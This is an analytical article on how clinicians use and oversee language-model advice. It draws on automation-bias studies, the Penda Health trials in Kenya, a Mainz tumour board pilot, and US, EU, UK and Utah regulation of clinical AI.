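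Errors of omission are harder to study, because the system produces nothing for anyone to accept. The review describes ten British breast-screening readers who interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the system to 39% with it. The sample was small and the test set contained an unusually large number of AI errors, but the result should concern any hospital that wants a language model to check records in the background and alert staff only when it detects a possible problem.

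### When the right answer is missing from the list

A model that lists ten possible diagnoses can mislead physicians by leaving out the right one. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested this with 28 physicians at a large Chinese hospital, from doctors just out of residency to consultant haematologists. Each physician used admission records to diagnose five patients with rare blood diseases. They answered again after seeing a list of ten diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and a third time after seeing the model's reasoning.

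The list helped the less experienced physicians so much that their results no longer differed significantly from the specialists'. But a list without the right diagnosis, which Yu and colleagues call a biased response, made physicians' results far more likely to stay the same or get worse (odds ratio 45.9, confidence interval 6 to 5,868). In the records that the researchers used to test the models beforehand, an earlier version of o1 left the right diagnosis off its list of ten about 30% of the time, so such lists would not be rare.

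The odds ratio is less alarming than it sounds because it mostly measures the absence of help. Physicians who don't know a rare disease can hardly improve by reading a list that omits it. The calculation groups them with any physicians who had the right diagnosis and dropped it, but the model harmed only the second group. The study is better evidence that a confident list of ten diagnoses doesn't prompt physicians to look beyond it.

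Physicians gave the biased lists low ratings for usefulness after learning the true diagnosis, so these ratings don't show that anyone distrusted the lists before then.

### Do explanations expose a wrong answer?

If a model gives its reasons, a physician should be able to find the faulty step. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and a scan. One group worked without a model. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

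| | Diagnosis alone | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Radiologists' gain over the group without a model | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Radiologists who gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.)

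Only the group that saw step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than the group without a model. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. Their figures offer little support for this when reasoning is compared with the diagnosis alone, because radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis about as often in both groups. The reasoning did look much safer than the list of five diagnoses. The researchers suggest that a list of five seems complete, so readers stop considering other diagnoses.

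Another explanation is that GPT-4 gave better answers when it had to reason step by step. In an analysis limited to cases where the model was equally right or wrong in all three formats, radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 94.0%, those with the list 95.8% and those with the diagnosis alone 89.6%, and the advantage of the reasoning was no longer significant. The reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. GPT-4 also made errors in different cases depending on the format, and the wrong diagnoses at the top of the lists may have been more tempting. Some radiologists who matched a wrong diagnosis would have made the same mistake on their own, but they can't be identified because nobody recorded what the radiologists thought beforehand.

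The blood disease study is a more direct test, because the same physicians answered before and after seeing the reasoning. Seeing it did not significantly improve their answers, and with a biased list the odds ratio for failing to improve was 54.2, no better than before. If the shortlist is wrong, the reasoning presumably argues well for a wrong diagnosis.

Other kinds of supporting material can increase trust without making the advice more reliable. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations made people trust a model's answers more, even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. The participants were not experts and only reported their trust, but the citations did cause the increase. In a second study they cite, coloured maps made radiologists quicker to accept an AI system's diagnoses, both right and wrong. The maps showed which part of an X-ray the system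 had used.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Training is the easiest remedy for hospitals to adopt, but there is little evidence that it works. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, which was not enough to keep them from doing worse with flawed advice. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

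Asking physicians to record their own answer first doesn't solve the problem either. Everyone in the dermatology study did so before seeing CORA's answer, and they still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers after wrong advice. They also had to judge each citation before they could change an answer, which should have slowed them down. The study had no comparison group that skipped these steps, so the steps may still have prevented some losses.

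The most encouraging result comes from a study of warning labels. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings by three models from other families. Physicians who saw the labels scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

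Because this result is randomised, the labels probably did help on these vignettes. It's less clear that they would work on a model's natural errors. A person had written the mistakes into ChatGPT's text, and there was no particular reason for three other models to make the same ones. Natural errors often overlap. In the South Korean tumour board study, all four models disagreed with the board about the same 17 patients. If the models were wrong about some of them, a rating from three such models might have produced a green light, which would have seemed to support a wrong answer, much as a citation can.

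We also can't tell from the gain in average score whether the labels made physicians reject more good advice. A red light on every recommendation would prevent errors of commission but also remove any benefit from the model. Qazi and colleagues could answer this by reporting results separately for vignettes with and without errors, and by recording physicians' answers before they saw the recommendation.

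Yu and colleagues suggest more specific safeguards, namely withholding answers when the model's confidence is low, labelling uncertainty, and combining answers from several models or repeated runs. Chanda and colleagues want systems to flag weak searches and to indicate whether a source proves the answer or only concerns the same subject. Neither group tested its proposals on physicians. To find out whether citations themselves cause the harm, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment in which physicians see right and wrong answers with a supporting passage, a passage that only matches the topic, a contradicting passage or no passage. If physicians still resisted wrong answers that came with only a topical match, their own doubts and confusing questions would probably explain the 8 in 23 better than the citations would.

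## What happened when models were used in the care of real patients?

The best evidence comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinicians there kept better records with a model's help and seemed to make fewer errors, but a randomised trial could not establish that their patients did better. No published trial appears to have measured outcomes for patients whose tumour board used a language model.

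Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care, often without a senior colleague to ask.

### An alert inside the patient record

Penda introduced its tool, AI Consult, in February 2024. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button in the patient's electronic record to get advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that clinicians often ignored good advice or never asked for any. Penda therefore rebuilt the tool in January 2025 to run in the background.

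Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the drugs, the software sends the record so far to the model, without the patient's name. The model returns one of three colours with a reason. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but she can still leave her decision unchanged. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient with tonsillitis whose blood test also showed anaemia. The clinician had recorded only the throat infection, and added iron-deficiency anaemia after the model flagged it.

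Penda had to solve several practical problems before the alerts were useful. Early versions produced too many red alerts about missing details of the patient's history, so the team set a more lenient threshold. Responses also slowed down when many clinicians used the tool at once. Some clinicians were used to writing their notes after sending the patient to the pharmacy, so alerts about the prescription came too late.

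### What the first version recommended

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 in which the clinician had requested the most comprehensive kind of advice. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases and contained invented or inaccurate content in 3.4%. In one record, the model read "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision.

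The panel found an actively harmful recommendation in 115 records (7.8%), most often an unsuitable drug or a missing diagnosis that the clinician should have considered. In 67 of those records, all or part of the harmful advice appeared in the final version. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed as a result.

The clinicians' own notes were a more common source of risk. The panel had safety concerns about 547 of the 1,469 records as written before the model gave any advice. After the advice, clinicians removed some or all of the risk in 118 of them. The researchers calculated that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice.

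That contrast looks like automation bias, but the figures probably exaggerate it. Acting on good advice usually meant changing the record, and in 62% of visits the advice led to no change. Some harmful advice, however, required no change. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, most were omissions, such as advice that endorsed a wrong drug the clinician had already written down. That drug would have stayed in the final record even if the clinician had never read the advice.

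The review had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the tool made care safer overall. Clinicians used it in 46.8% of consultations, and they may have chosen the harder ones.

### Fewer errors in 2025

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but their table lists 20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without it, which makes 39,579. OpenAI's summary gives 20,859 for the first group, which matches the reported total, so someone probably swapped two digits.

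A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, from March onwards, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool and treatment errors were 13% less common. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without.

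The physicians who rated the visits often disagreed about what counted as an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. But when raters don't know which group a visit belongs to, random disagreement tends to hide a real difference rather than create a false one. A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer ones. If a clinician told a mother when to bring her child back but didn't write it down, a rater could mark the treatment plan as deficient, while the same visit might have passed if the tool had led the clinician to record the advice. Better note-taking is a less convincing explanation for the finding that clinicians with the tool prescribed the wrong drugs less often.

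The software may not explain all of the improvement either. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% less common with the tool, a difference that could easily be chance, and clinicians left many red alerts unresolved. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached clinicians individually, and told each of them how they ranked against colleagues in resolving red alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. Penda aimed this campaign at the clinicians who had the tool, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the coaching.

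OpenAI funded the study and selected the physicians who rated the notes, and seven of the 18 co-authors worked there. This involvement was a good reason to want an independent trial, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

Penda also phoned patients about a week after their visit, and fewer than four in ten answered. Of those who did, 3.8% in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance.

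The tool also ran for the comparison group, but its output was hidden. One patient in that group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, died. The model had produced several red alerts about the need for a closer heart and lung examination, but nobody saw them. In the group with the tool, an infant with fever and low blood oxygen died after the model produced red alerts that recommended giving oxygen. It's unclear whether the clinician saw them, because alerts did not display reliably in the first weeks. Penda's reviewers thought that following the alerts might have prevented both deaths.

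### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

The independent trial began four days after that rollout ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, under the title *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. In this design, called a cluster-randomised trial, all of a clinician's patients belong to the same group. If the researchers had randomised patients individually, each clinician would have had to switch between working with and without the tool, and could have used what they learned from it when working without it.

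The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a life-threatening event. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group the patient was in.

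Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with the tool, so the adjusted result favours the tool even though the raw failure rate was slightly lower without it.

The likely reason is that the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

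| | Treatment failures with the tool | Treatment failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 31 of 1,400 (2.2%) |

Patients do better with the tool at both clinics. Yet the overall failure rate is higher with the tool, because most of the patients it is used for are at clinic A, where failures are more common with or without it. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjustment largely removes the problem by comparing patients within the same clinic.

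Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but their estimate that the tool did better at 14 of the 16 clinics fits this account. The statistical method pulls the estimate for each small clinic towards the average for all the clinics, so these are not 14 separate confirmations.

The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds. The researchers estimate between 13 fewer and 1 more failures per 1,000 patients. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. A benefit that large now looks unlikely, but a smaller benefit or no benefit is still possible.

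The interval is too wide to support the abstract's statement that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure". It is also too wide to present the 0.77 as a 23% reduction. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it died or were admitted to hospital. The abstract calls the tool safe, but the researchers acknowledge that these numbers are too small to rule out rare harms.

The trial may also have underestimated the tool's benefit, because many clinicians in the comparison group had probably used some version of it before. Penda's staff could use the first version in 2024, and about half of the clinicians at 15 clinics had just used the second for eleven weeks. If clinicians in the comparison group had learned from the tool, their patients would have benefited too. Korom and colleagues found signs of such learning in 2025. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that triggered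 a red alert on a first check fell from 45% to 35%.

### Better records without clearly better outcomes

Physicians on the trial's expert panel also reviewed 2,000 patient records. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with the tool. Patients still didn't clearly benefit, which could have several explanations.

Most patients in the trial were going to recover anyway. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, told NIHR Birmingham BRC that many conditions in primary care get better without much treatment. The 2025 figures imply that the tool prevents 72 treatment errors in every 1,000 visits. If one in 50 of those errors would have led to treatment failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent between one and two of the about 20 failures that normally occur per 1,000 patients. The trial was far too small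 to detect a difference of that size.

The records may also have improved more than the care. Clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so a plan might look better on paper without the patient receiving anything different. Agweyu and colleagues mostly found no clear difference in the specific decisions they measured. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Clinicians also started treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure about as often in both groups. Some prescriptions probably changed, because spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, more than the four cents the model cost. But the researchers added this analysis after the trial, so it needs confirmation.

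Two weeks is also too short to see the benefit of some good decisions. A clinician who notices untreated high blood pressure may prevent a stroke ten years later, but this would not affect the trial's main outcome.

Patients' behaviour can make worse care look better. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate drug later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Perhaps some patients wanted an antibiotic they didn't need and were satisfied when they got it. A hospital that judged a model by how many patients went elsewhere could reward bad prescribing.

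*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) points out that process outcomes are easier to attribute to a model than patient outcomes such as death, which depend on many other factors.

### How clinicians answered 1,000 red alerts

The trial's expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated the model's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The panel found the clinician's response justified in 284 cases.

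Clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so they had followed at least part of it in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses. In most of these cases, they presumably did something about the problem, but not enough. This is the opposite of automation bias, and keeping a clinician in charge doesn't prevent it.

Some of the clinicians may have had better reasons than the panel could see. One complained in the 2025 survey that the tool gave a red alert for injections even after the clinician had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. Clinicians may also know things about a patient that are not in the record.

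The 2025 study offers some evidence about errors that triggered no alert, which a review of red alerts can't reveal. Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of the visits in which the tool's last check of the treatment was red, and in 34% of those in which it was green. The colour was therefore informative, but a green result was weak evidence that the treatment was free of error. These rates, like the other error rates, depend on raters who often disagreed.

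### A tumour board that saw the models' answers

A head and neck tumour board in Mainz, Germany, has used language models in its meetings, though only for 17 patients (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, 2026). To protect privacy, the researchers ran two small open models, Google's gemma-3-12b and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on an ordinary hospital laptop, so no patient data left the hospital.

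The board discussed each patient as usual and made its recommendation before members saw what the models had recommended. The ethics committee required this order, and allowed the board to change its recommendation only if a model's output showed that the board had overlooked or misjudged something. This protected patients from automation bias, although members might have been reluctant to reopen a decision they had just made.

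The board changed one of its 17 recommendations, adding a follow-up examination after Gemma flagged an incidental finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up. With so few patients, the true rate of such changes could be anywhere from close to zero to 29%. There was also no comparison group, so somebody might have noticed the finding later anyway. The missed follow-up was much like the missing heart ultrasound in Mrs Keller's case, a gap in the record that a careful reader could have found before the meeting.

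The models were much less useful for choosing a treatment. Gemma agreed with the board in 16 cases on whether to aim for a cure, but its first choice of treatment fully matched the board's in only six. Gpt-oss matched the board's treatment in seven cases, and in another seven it called for more tests without making a clear recommendation. Both models sometimes misread the case. One mistook a diagnostic removal of the tonsils for an operation to cure the cancer.

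In 30% of their ratings, board members judged that gemma's answer could improve the decision, and in 27% that it could endanger the patient. The figures for gpt-oss were 23% and 17%. Both models were very small, and larger ones would probably do better. The study did not follow the patients to see how they fared.

### Other studies with real patients

In a prospective study, researchers collect new cases as they arise, but the model may have no influence on anyone's care. *Concordance between GPT-4 and a multidisciplinary tumor board in pancreatic cancer* describes a prospective pilot study in which GPT-4's treatment strategy matched the board's for 33 of 45 patients. This result measures only agreement with the board. Palzer and colleagues call for prospective research on patient outcomes before hospitals use models routinely.

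*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) cites a prospective evaluation of a language-model system in an emergency department. Agweyu and colleagues cite two other randomised trials from 2026, one of a chatbot for primary care and the other of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary to specialist care. Neither trial concerns a tumour board's treatment decisions.

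### How far the Kenyan results carry over

The tool probably reduced errors more at Penda than it would among specialists. Clinical officers have less training than physicians, and raters in the 2025 study found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool. The trials on test cases also suggest that people who already know more gain less from a model. Richard Riley, another of the researchers, told NIHR Birmingham BRC that the results still need testing in richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

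The lack of a clear benefit for patients doesn't apply to other settings either. Only 136 of the 9,347 patients in the main analysis were over 55, and the researchers excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency care, so neither Mrs Keller nor a patient who needed resuscitation would have been typical of this trial. Six in ten patients had an infection or a fever, and most would have recovered even after a mediocre decision. A poor choice of cancer treatment can shorten a patient's life by years, so preventing one such error could do far more good than in this trial, and following one piece of bad advice could do far more harm.

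Clinicians' response to the tool is more likely to be similar elsewhere. Many ignored good alerts until managers gave them coaching and feedback, and specialists may be even less willing to change a decision because of an alert. Alerts would also need to reach specialists early enough to act on. Penda's alerts were of little use once the patient had left for the pharmacy, and a tumour board that first learns of a missing scan during its meeting may have to wait another week to decide.

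## What can human oversight catch, and what do the rules require of it?

Rules for medical AI usually rely on a clinician to catch the model's errors. To do that, the clinician needs information the model hasn't filtered, enough time to look at it, the skill to judge the case unaided, and the authority to overrule the model. A review that lacks any one of these will catch few errors.

Suppose, using invented rates, that a model makes 100 errors and the reviewer has the facts that would expose 80 of them. She has time to look properly at 40 of those 80, recognises 30 of the errors she looks at, and gets the decision changed in 27 cases. The other 73 errors get through, even though none of the rates looks disastrous. With enough time to look at every case she would correct 54 errors, whereas with full authority to change decisions but no extra time she would correct only 30. A hospital should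 therefore find out which condition is weakest before it pays for a second reviewer or a training course.

Clinicians in Kenya had the authority to ignore the model's advice, but this was not enough to keep some harmful advice out of patients' records.

### The tumour board and the triage desk

A tumour board has plenty of skill, but it is often short of time and depends on a summary. If it has 90 minutes for 30 patients, each gets three minutes. Suppose a model wrote Mrs Keller's half-page summary from her record and left out her heart attack. The surgeon, radiologist, pathologist and oncologist would all read the same incomplete summary. Several readers usually catch more errors than one reader does because each may notice something different, but none of them can notice a fact missing from the only document they share. The board would have to depend on someone who had met Mrs Keller or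 opened her record to catch the omission.

The risk is greater if the same model also recommends the treatment, because its recommendation will fit its own summary. If the board decides before seeing the model's recommendation, as in Mainz, a faulty summary could still mislead it. A hospital could have a junior doctor take the key facts straight from the record, or check a random sample of the model's summaries against the records.

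The triage nurse is in nearly the opposite position. She can see Mr Duarte and count his breaths, so she has information that no model has filtered. But she has only seconds or minutes to decide, and other patients are waiting. If a model proposes level 3, she can accept it with one click, but to change it she has to check him again. If she sees 60 patients in a shift and the model is wrong about three of them, she has to find those three among 57 correct ratings. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and a heavy caseload, all of which are normal at a triage desk.

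The nurse also has less authority than she appears to. Colleagues already press nurses to give less urgent ratings when the department is full, and a less urgent rating from a model would give them another argument. For some errors, a simple rule would be a better safeguard than relying on the nurse to notice. Software that flags any level 3 rating for an adult with a heart rate above 100 would always catch Mr Duarte's case, if somebody had entered his pulse.

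### Does the skill last?

A clinician who works with an AI system every day may become worse at judging cases without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began routinely using a polyp-detecting system in late 2021. It compares colonoscopies from September 2021 to March 2022 that doctors did without the system, before and after its introduction.

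Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% afterwards. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills endoscopists*, the confidence interval for this 6-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. In an analysis that also accounted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the change.

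Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the result. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the system's effect from that of other changes at the time, such as in the doctors' workload. A lower detection rate also doesn't necessarily mean that the doctors lost skill, since those who had got used to the system might have searched less carefully when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues conclude only that AI exposure "might" reduce detection, and they describe this as an effect on behaviour.

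The comparison should also include the system's benefits. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which a detection system raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Patients may therefore benefit while such a system is running but be worse off when it is unavailable.

The Polish study concerned spotting growths in images, which is a different skill from choosing between surgery and chemotherapy, so the 6-point fall can't predict how using language models would affect a tumour board. The concern may be greater for trainees. A junior doctor who writes Mrs Keller's summary has to recognise that a heart attack four years ago matters, and may never learn to make that judgement if a model always writes the first draft.

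### The US rules

A US law of 2016 exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised in January, explains which software qualifies. The software must meet four criteria, the first of which excludes programs that analyse medical images or certain signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. A model that reads Mrs Keller's scan would therefore not be exempt, but one that reads the radiologist's report might be.

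Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* lists the others. The software must display or analyse medical information, and it must support a healthcare professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Its maker must also intend the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

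This fourth criterion comes close to requiring effective oversight, but it concerns what the maker intends, not how often clinicians catch errors. A model that cites its sources could meet it, even though physicians in the dermatology study often abandoned correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

Lawyers disagree about whether the revision loosens the rules for urgent decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA moved the limit on time-critical uses to the fourth criterion, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* presents the change as a loosening, because FDA removed time pressure and automation bias from its discussion of the third criterion. Covington's reading is more convincing,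 because FDA still lists software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours as a device, as Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes.

Software that proposes Mr Duarte's triage level would therefore probably count as a device, although Covington notes that FDA has not defined "time-critical". A tool for tumour boards is more likely to go unregulated, because the treatment decision can usually wait a few days. But the board may have only three minutes to review the advice, and it is unclear whether FDA would consider that. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, add that the guidance never specifically mentions AI.

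### European and British rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 requires hospitals and other organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

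The two articles cover skill and authority, and partly cover information, but neither sets a minimum time for review. Awareness may not help much, since the trained physicians in Pakistan still did worse when given flawed advice.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Act's own list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is part of a product covered by other EU safety laws. Many medical devices fall into this second group.

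In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency applies its general rules for medical devices to language models. It said in 2023 that a model developed or adapted for a medical purpose would probably count as a device, while a general-purpose model that nobody markets for medical use probably would not. A British doctor who pastes a case into an ordinary chatbot may therefore be using a product that no regulator has assessed for that purpose, in which case her own review is the main safeguard. In September 2025 the agency announced a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in healthcare.

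The European Society for Medical Oncology's October 2025 guidance on language models distinguishes tools for patients, tools for clinicians and systems that work in the background of the hospital record. For clinicians' tools, the society asks for formal validation, openness about limitations and a human who is explicitly accountable for the final decision. It also asks hospitals to monitor background systems continuously and to tell clinicians when one is running. Otherwise, clinicians would not know that a summary came from a model and might need questioning.

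### Utah's automated prescriptions

Utah is testing prescription renewals with less human review. The company Doctronic uses generative AI there to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the system checks the patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company follows a contract with safety and privacy protections.

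In Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI prescription refill system, human review decreases in phases. In the first phase, a physician must approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacist. In the second, the system can send renewals directly to the pharmacist, and physicians check 10% of its decisions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the third, review relies on random samples.

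The state has since tightened the conditions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic could originally apply to leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 in each group of medicines. The state also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines.

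In the first five months, the system recommended renewal for 72% of requests. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information for the other 9%. For every 100 requests, the system would therefore have renewed six or seven that a physician held back.

The published results also include a higher figure, 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first physician or a second one approved it. The second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so this step could raise the rate but not lower it. A second review of the approved renewals might have raised new doubts.

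The system passed the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, and the reviewers considered this too cautious in 31% of those cases. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. Tuning would speed up some harmless renewals, but it could also cause the system to approve some requests that should go to a physician.

The physicians who did these reviews worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal from what the AI had gathered, so if it never asked about a new rash, they might not have known about it. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News in *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that when a patient mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal, a clinician considers whether the drug is the cause. An independent evaluation has begun, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare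 AI*, a presentation to the medical board.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. It also had no robust evidence of benefit, and outside testers who tried to trick the system had found potential vulnerabilities. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician checks every renewal. The lack of reported incidents is reassuring about the system with that check, but these results can't show how safe it would be without it.

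The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and Fierce Healthcare reports that the board called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The state kept the pilot going and set up a working group with the board. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, even though its exemption for decision support covers software for professionals, while Doctronic's users are patients.

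In October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, began offering new prescriptions for acne in Utah. Its software examines a scan of the patient's face and chooses among eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician will check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' in weekly reviews afterwards. After that, a physician will check at least 10% once a month.

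Checking a sample of a system's outputs can show how often it makes mistakes, but rarely stops a particular one. Suppose the software writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are wrong. A random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and any error it did find would already have reached the patient. This may be acceptable for an acne cream that could irritate the skin, but not for chemotherapy or for a patient whose breathing is failing.

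### A name on the prescription

Every prescription in Utah's pilots carries a clinician's name, even when no clinician has looked at it. Critics of mandatory signatures argue that this assigns blame without improving safety, since clinicians can't prevent errors in prescriptions they never saw. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system they barely control. A tumour board member who approves a model's plan after three minutes is in a similar position. If she is officially responsible for every missed error, the hospital has less reason to give her more time and the company has less reason to improve the model.

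These critics can also point to evidence that less human work doesn't always mean worse care. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI support for breast screening cut the reading workload by 44%. Doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and cancers found between screenings were no more common with it. But nobody has shown the same for a tumour board. The trial covered a narrow image-reading task in which people still took part, and it measured what happened when they did less.

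The opposing view is that accountability requires a person who can refuse. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools shouldn't practise medicine on their own and that he doubts they can meet the standards expected of humans. A person can respond to something no protocol anticipated, as the oncologist did when she learned that Mrs Keller's husband had dementia. Patients can also ask a doctor for reasons, and a licensing board can take away the doctor's licence.

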